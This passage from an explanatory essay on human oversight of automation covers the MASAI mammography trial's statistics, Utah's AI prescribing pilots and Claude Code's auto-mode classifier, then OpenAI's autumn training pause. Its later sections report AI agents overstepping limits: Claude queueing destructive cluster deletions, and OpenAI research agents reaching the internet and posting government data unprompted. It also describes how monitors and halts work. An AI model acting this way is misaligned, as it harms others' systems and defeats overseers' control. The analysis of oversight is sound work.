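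A 44% cut leaves slightly more than one reading per scan on average, instead of two. False alarms did not increase, affecting about 15 in every 1,000 women without cancer in both groups. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on doctors' reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 participants, radiologists called back 2.2% of women when using AI and 2.0% when not.

Finding more cancers at screening does not prove that a programme is better, because some cancers grow too slowly ever to cause harm. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them was useful. A stricter test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after an all-clear, either before the next screening or within two years. This was the trial's main outcome. If radiologists reading alone were missing dangerous tumours, more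 interval cancers should have appeared. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group.

### Showing that one reader is not worse

An ordinary significance test can't show that the new arrangement is as good as the old one, because a trial may simply be too small to detect a difference. In a non-inferiority test, researchers decide how much worse a new method could be and still be acceptable, then check whether the results rule out anything beyond that margin. MASAI's margin was 20%. The interval cancer rate in the AI group, divided by the rate in the other group, therefore had to stay below 1.20 even at the top of its 95% range:

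1.55 / 1.76 ≈ 0.88, with a 95% range of 0.65 to 1.18

The new method passed narrowly. The range given by The ASCO Post runs from 0.70 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women to 0.28 more, or one more for every 3,600. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a 12% reduction, but the range for the ratio of the two rates includes 1, meaning no difference, so chance could easily explain the reduction.

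Someone has to judge how many additional interval cancers would be acceptable in exchange for 44% fewer readings, because statistics can't determine the right margin. The test also needs a large trial. With a tenth as many women and the same rates, the range would have been about 0.34 to 2.25. Researchers could then have truthfully reported "no significant difference" even if the new method had doubled the number of interval cancers. A taxi company could not copy this design with a small fleet, because serious crashes are much rarer per journey than interval cancers are per screening.

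### What the trial leaves open

MASAI removed the second reader from most scans but kept a radiologist on every one. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that software alone performed about as well as radiologists had on past screening scans. Removing the last radiologist could still mean missing more cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the version MASAI used gave its top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening. If MASAI's cancers were similar, about one in eight of those found at screening, or 0.8 per 1,000 women, came from scans with lower scores, where a single radiologist had to notice them. A programme that left those scans to the software could lose more than half of the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women that the trial detected.

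The trial also removed one reader and gave the remaining one the software's help at the same time. The software may have helped find more cancers than the missing reader would have. As in the invented example at the start, a better overall result does not mean the person removed was catching nothing. To measure what the second reader still contributes, researchers would need a third group in which two radiologists read every scan with AI.

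*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which Dembrower and colleagues kept both radiologists and added the software as an independent third reader. If the software scored a scan above a set level, radiologists discussed the scan together even if neither had flagged it. This worked better than conventional reading, but it doesn't relieve a shortage of radiologists.

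MASAI also can't show what happens to radiologists' skills over many years. Its radiologists had presumably learned to read scans without AI, so the results may depend on skills that later generations won't have, as Bainbridge feared for automated plants. In colonoscopy, doctors' skills may already have declined. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of examinations before the clinics introduced it and 22% afterward. Other changes at the clinics could explain part of the fall.

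Sorting also changes how often radiologists see cancer. By the rough estimate above, a radiologist who reads only the lower-scored scans would find cancer in about 1 in 1,000. Radiologists are more likely to miss cancers when they are that rare. Practice images like those Epping and colleagues used for blood cells might help.

Finally, a newer version of the software gave its top score to more of the cancers that screening had found (93.5%), but not to more of the interval cancers (44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version). It therefore improved mainly on cancers that radiologists were already finding. A programme that installs it will be using software that MASAI did not test, and nobody can run a five-year trial for every update.

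Jessie Gommers, the trial's lead author, said the results "potentially justify" using AI to relieve radiologists, who could then do other work and shorten waiting times (AJMC, 2026). That is a fair conclusion for a programme short of radiologists, provided that one radiologist still reads each scan.

### Utah's two prescribing pilots

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside a state rule for one company for up to 12 months if the agency that regulates the field agrees. The office signed its first prescribing agreement in October 2025 with Doctronic, a New York company whose software renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that the service started that December.

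Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further because its software makes the first prescription. Patients give their health history and upload photographs of their face in different lighting (KSL, *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). The software then assesses the acne and recommends a treatment. The service costs $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

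| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| What the software decides | Whether to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days | Whether a patient has treatable acne, and which treatment to start |
| Drugs | About 190, including blood thinners | A few treatments applied to the skin |
| A physician approves each prescription | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs | First 100 patients |
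| A physician reviews each decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| After that | A monthly review of 5 to 10% | A weekly sample |

The Doctronic figures come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Accounts of Nolla's stages differ slightly. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that the second stage covers about 500 patients after the first 100. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* require two independent physicians to approve each prescription in the first stage, and describe the last stage as a monthly audit of at least 10%.

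Nolla's software may prescribe only mild first treatments such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, all applied to the skin. It may not prescribe pills, hormones or isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug. It must refuse or pass to a clinician any patient who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. Patients can also ask to speak to a physician at any time for free.

If a patient suffers severe harm, the software fails critically or data leaks, Nolla must tell the state within 24 hours, and physicians go back to approving every prescription. This makes the removal of physician approval easy to reverse, as long as Nolla keeps enough physicians available. The state can also end the agreement at any time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service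 to exclude liability for harm that the software causes, and from implying that Utah endorses its product.

### What 100 or 500 clean cases show

Automated prescribing is easier to test than automated driving in one important way, because the software completes its decision before a physician sees it and the record shows what it would have done alone. Waymo had to estimate what its cars would have done if no human had taken over, by replaying the takeovers in simulation.

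If physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases, the highest plausible error rate is 3% by the rule of three (3/100). After 500 cases without an error, it is 0.6% (3/500). That is probably low enough for acne creams, because a wrong cream usually irritates the skin or leaves the acne no better, and the patient can stop using it. Even at 3%, the 400 patients in the second stage would receive about 12 wrong prescriptions, and physicians would review each one soon afterwards. At 0.6%, 10,000 later patients would receive about 60 wrong prescriptions. The main danger is to someone the software should have refused, such as a pregnant woman who doesn't mention her pregnancy.

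Checking 500 cases without finding an error would not be enough for riskier drugs. Doctronic's list includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots. Too much can cause a fatal bleed and too little can allow a stroke, so 60 errors in 10,000 renewals would be unacceptable. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, physicians would have to check 30,000 cases without finding an error. Isotretinoin, an acne drug, can cause severe birth defects, and American pharmacies may dispense it only under a special safety programme, which NCPA's *Stay up to date on isotretinoin REMS program* (2026) describes. Five hundred acne cases without an error would not justify letting Nolla's software prescribe it.

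Doctronic's original threshold was especially weak because it spread 250 patients over about 190 drugs, little more than one patient per drug. The software could have passed after handling hardly any blood thinners. Utah later required 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs, which limits the plausible error rate in each to 1.2%. It also removed flecainide, which can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms, and butalbital, which can be addictive, from the list.

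For Nolla to advance, the state requires that physicians agree with the software at least 95% of the time and that the software never miss a "hard stop", a rule that blocks a prescription for somebody like a pregnant patient. Software that physicians would disagree with in 8% of cases still has an 18% chance of reaching 95 agreements out of 100. Many disagreements may be harmless, as when two dermatologists choose different creams, but the percentage counts them the same as dangerous mistakes, so the hard-stop requirement matters more. Doctronic's agreement lists how often physicians agree with the software as a benchmark but gives no number.

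If the physicians notice only half of the errors, these limits double, to 6% after 100 cases and 1.2% after 500. The physicians see the software's recommendation before deciding whether to approve it, so they may anchor on it, as the participants in Green and Chen's pretrial experiment did. Nolla could reduce this risk by having them choose a treatment before they see the software's choice.

Fadul also cites more than 10,000 cases that Nolla tested before the launch. Ten thousand cases without an error would lower the limit to 0.03%, but Fadul did not tell KSL how many errors there were. Doctronic's earlier evidence came from a study co-written by its chief executive, in which the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care visits. Those visits were not renewals, so the figure is only indirect evidence of how well the software renews prescriptions.

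Neither pilot has a comparison group like MASAI's. The physicians' agreement shows whether the software prescribes as they would, but not whether patients' skin improves as much as it would under a physician's care. Utah could test this cheaply for acne by randomly assigning some of Nolla's patients to a physician and comparing photographs of the two groups a few months later.

### How long a small sample takes to notice a problem

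After the 500th patient, the state will depend heavily on samples to detect whether the software has got worse. Suppose Nolla's software writes 200 prescriptions a week, a physician checks 20 of them, and an update doubles the error rate from 1% to 2%. The physician would go from finding an average of one error every five weeks to one every two and a half. It would take a long time to distinguish that increase from chance.

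The state could set an alarm to go off when there are too many errors to put down to chance. In 910 checked prescriptions, it should expect about 9 errors at the old rate and 18 at double that rate. If the alarm is set at 15 errors, a Poisson calculation shows that it would go off less than 5% of the time if the rate hasn't changed, and about 80% of the time if the rate has doubled. At 20 prescriptions a week, checking 910 would take 46 weeks, which is nearly the whole pilot.

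| Error rate before it doubles (invented figures) | Prescriptions to check | Time at 20 a week | Time at 200 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 180 | 9 weeks | Under a week |
| 1% | About 910 | 46 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 0.1% | About 9,100 | Almost 9 years | 46 weeks |

Safer software takes longer to check, because its errors are rarer. A test that updates its tally each week could shorten the check somewhat, and patients' complaints might reveal a problem earlier. A sudden breakdown is much easier to detect with a small sample. If an update made 30% of prescriptions wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the next 20 checked would be less than one in 1,000.

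Over the 46 weeks, the doubling would produce about 90 additional wrong prescriptions. The delay is tolerable for acne creams because most of these errors would do little harm, but 90 more errors with blood thinners could mean several deaths. A company could shorten the delay by having physicians review every prescription for a few weeks after each major update, then go back to reviewing a sample.

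### Access to care and the doctors' objections

The case for both pilots is that many people wait too long for a doctor, or never see one. Doctronic's proposal cites a report that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of the county. Patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need, so the harm from an occasional wrong renewal has to be weighed against the harm from missed ones. Doctronic also argues that doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If so, the software's questions could be more thorough than the usual check. Fadul argues that dermatologists should spend their time on melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, instead of routine cases such as acne.

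In April 2026, the doctors on the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing, called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. They had learned about it only after the service was running. The board argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgment, because a patient may have developed side effects, started another drug or come to need a different dose. Without that judgment, a patient could remain on an outdated treatment for months or years.

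The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan, that the software asks about side effects and other drugs, and that patients still need to see a clinician at regular intervals. It also said that a physician was still approving every renewal. That was a good reason not to stop the pilot in April, but it did not answer the board's objection to the later stages, in which the physician would see a renewal only afterwards or not at all.

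The board has since gained more influence. It set up a working group that meets regularly with the state's AI office, and board members helped plan Nolla's pilot.

Assigning blame is also difficult. Every prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, even in the last stage, when the physician may never have looked at it. The Doctronic agreement protects physicians from professional discipline if all they did was lend their name to a renewal, but patients can still sue. The state also requires companies to carry insurance for the software's mistakes or cover the cost themselves. These rules should spare the physician some of the blame that fell on Vasquez in Arizona, and they give the company a financial reason to keep checking.

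Fadul would like Nolla's service to accept patients from the age of 13 and sees promise in using AI to treat influenza and urinary tract infections. A urinary tract infection can spread to the kidneys if the software chooses the wrong antibiotic, so a clean record of prescribing acne creams would not justify starting a service for these infections with the same number of supervised patients, 100.

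## AI coding agents: users who stop approving each step

Programmers who use an AI coding agent can stop checking its actions by changing a setting. They do not need a permit or a trial, whereas Nolla Health needs Utah's agreement before its physicians can check fewer prescriptions. Many programmers have stopped checking, and in August 2026 the maker of one popular agent changed the default setting.

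### Where a person can step in

A coding agent combines a language model, which generates text and code, with software that lets the model act on a computer. The user describes a task, such as fixing a bug in a shop's checkout page. The model picks an action, and the software carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the task is finished or the model needs information from the user. The software can also pause for the user's approval before an action.

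| Action | Ordinary use | What can go wrong | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a file | Correcting a calculation | A new fault that nobody notices | Usually, if the project keeps earlier versions |
| Running a command | Running the project's tests | Deleting a database | Only with a backup |
| Reaching the network | Downloading a code library | Publishing private code or passwords | No, once somebody has copied them |

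Claude Code, an agent from Anthropic, originally asked users for approval before editing files or running commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users could avoid the prompts by confining the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. They could also turn off all prompts with an option that has "dangerously" in its name.

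### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the company's models in other firms' products. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, people with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for every action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 or more. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes.

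The approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start, so comparing them with beginners does not show how much any one person's habits changed.

Interruptions also rise partly because users who switch off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action and have to interrupt it instead.

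### Complacency or good sense

These users may be growing complacent after hundreds of sessions without a problem, or they may be moving sensibly from approving each decision to watching and intervening. In support of the second reading, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers begin overseeing an agent when they configure it and plan the work, and later verify what it produces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Reading plans closely and commands quickly could be a good use of attention, because a bad plan can waste an hour and most commands are harmless.

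The 97% approval rate doesn't show whether users are paying attention, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of commands if only 3% deserved refusal. The share of dangerous commands that users refuse is more informative, and Anthropic measured it in a coding study. It hired 1,053 professional testers without telling them which behaviour it was measuring, and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

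That fall looks like complacency, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers were also working in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, so programmers may be more careful with their own projects.

Both readings could be true. If people approving a long series of commands catch only one dangerous command in twenty, they lose little by stopping. Whether they are right to stop depends on how many dangerous actions they catch by watching instead. Anthropic has not published that figure.

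The number of interruptions is a poor measure of oversight, because an interruption may prevent a disaster or merely add a request. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) show that user activity is weak evidence of effective oversight. They had 36 people complete short programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a fault the automatic tests did not detect. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults. They did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but their checks produced evidence that could have exposed the fault in only 35. When they missed a fault, they usually rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Better Python programmers caught more faults, but people with more experience of AI agents did not.

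Anthropic could separate the two readings by planting harmless test errors in the sessions of consenting users and following the same people from their first session to their 750th. Users who divide their attention sensibly should keep catching serious errors while letting more of the trivial ones pass. If users are growing complacent, they should miss more of the serious errors too, and interrupt later, after the damage is done. Records of what each interruption changed would also help.

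### An automated check replaces the prompts

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, unless the user had already chosen another setting. In this mode a classifier, a separate automated check, reviews each action instead of the user, so users now approve each step only if they opt out of auto mode. The classifier blocks actions that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user for approval again.

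Anthropic tested this change before making it. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%), and the human testers caught six of the 116 it missed. At their overall catch rate of 13.6%, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116 if their misses were independent of the classifier's. The testers and the classifier therefore tended to miss the same commands, and using both would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%.

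The experiment is good evidence that the classifier catches more than a tester clicking through prompts, but weaker evidence that it catches more than a programmer protecting a live system. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But an AI model graded the sessions, and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

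### Choosing what to review

Review is much cheaper when it concentrates on the actions most likely to do harm. In a hypothetical example, one command in 10,000 is dangerous, and a programmer paid $60 an hour spends five seconds on each prompt and catches 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Each catch then costs about $6,100 of the programmer's time. If the software asked only about the 2% of commands that nobody could undo, and all the dangerous ones were among them, each catch would cost about $120. With fewer prompts, the programmer would also have time to read each one properly.

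This works only if the software can pick out the right cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that work through long tasks, cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed humans to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on checking medical records, not coding. The researchers gave 16 systems 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system stated its confidence in each answer. Answers below a chosen confidence level would go to a human reviewer, whom the researchers assumed to be right 90% of the time. They set the level for each system on half the cases and tested it on the other half.

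The two systems were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was right 72.8% of the time by itself, and Anthropic's Sonnet 5, at 72.5%. The 76% was a minimum that each had to clear even at the low end of its confidence range. With review, their estimated reliability was 82.8% and 85.6%, so Sonnet 5 did better with about a quarter less human work. The overall figure combines the answers that nobody reviewed with those that somebody did:

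*reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × 0.9*

GPT-5.4: 0.608 × 0.782 + 0.392 × 0.9 ≈ 0.828

Sonnet 5: 0.704 × 0.838 + 0.296 × 0.9 ≈ 0.856

The answers that Sonnet 5 did not send for review were right about 84% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4, because its confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

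The researchers set each confidence level so that accuracy reached 81% on the first half of the cases, leaving a margin above 76%. Suppose a system is right 72.5% of the time and its reviewers are right 90% of the time. If the system sends answers to review at random, each review raises the chance of a right answer by 17.5 points, so people must review about 49% of the answers to reach 81%. If it sends only wrong answers, each review adds 90 points, and reviewing about 9% is enough.

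| How the system picks answers for review | Share that people review |
|---|---|
| At random (calculated) | 49% |
| By GPT-5.4's confidence (measured) | 39% |
| By Sonnet 5's confidence (measured) | 30% |
| With perfect knowledge of its errors (calculated) | 9% |

Two equally accurate systems could therefore differ fivefold in the human work they require. The measured gap is approximate because some systems use only a few confidence values, so a small change in the chosen confidence level can send many more cases to review. Qwen-3.7-Plus needed far more review than the equally accurate MiniMax-M3 (61.9% against 33.9%), even though Qwen's confidence was a better guide to its errors.

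The results also depend on how often the imaginary reviewers are right. Chatrath and colleagues calculate that GPT-5.4 would miss the 76% requirement if reviewers were right less than about 80% of the time, and Sonnet 5 would miss it if they were right less than about 68%. Real code reviewers may not be that accurate, judging by how many faults Dissanayake's participants missed.

Agents also overlook signs of their own mistakes. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven of those 68. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, by ai-agent-economy, reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it. But like a Waymo that requests help, it can ask only about problems it has detected.

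### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI tightened oversight in autumn 2026 after its own agents acted in ways it had not intended. In late September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, and it resumed on 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again.

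In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that training now runs without internet access and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet anyway. Staff can also halt a research job centrally, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that OpenAI monitors all internal uses where a model has access to tools.

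The 35 seconds start when somebody orders the halt, and noticing the problem may take much longer. Under the procedure OpenAI announced in August, its monitoring tools had up to 30 minutes to alert staff to worrying activity, and staff had another 30 to rule out a false alarm before they had to pause the job, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If those limits still apply, detection and human judgment could take a hundred times as long as the halt. The automatic stop avoids that delay, but only for the events OpenAI has set it to detect.

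### How agents differ from cars

A person can approve a coding agent's actions one by one because the agent can safely wait for each approval, which a car on the road cannot do. Once the user turns off approval prompts, however, the agent can do a great deal before anyone reads what it is doing. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

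Most, but not all, of an agent's mistakes are easier to undo than a crash. Wang and colleagues note that a test database can be reset, "but a sent message stays sent". Users can also restore the approval prompts at once, whereas a taxi company has to find and train safety drivers. But by then, users may no longer be able to judge the commands they approve. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now generated everything.

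A driver who stops watching the road risks their own life as well as other people's, while a programmer who stops watching an agent mostly risks lost work. But the agent may also leak customers' data or disturb systems that belong to somebody else. Condon describes a case in which OpenAI's agents found information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. The information was already public, but the agency had no say in whether anyone supervised the agents. Users who skip approval to save time may therefore accept more risk than they would if they bore all the harm. An employer that would have to pay for a leak can overrule them, because Claude Code lets administrators lock the approval setting for a whole organisation.
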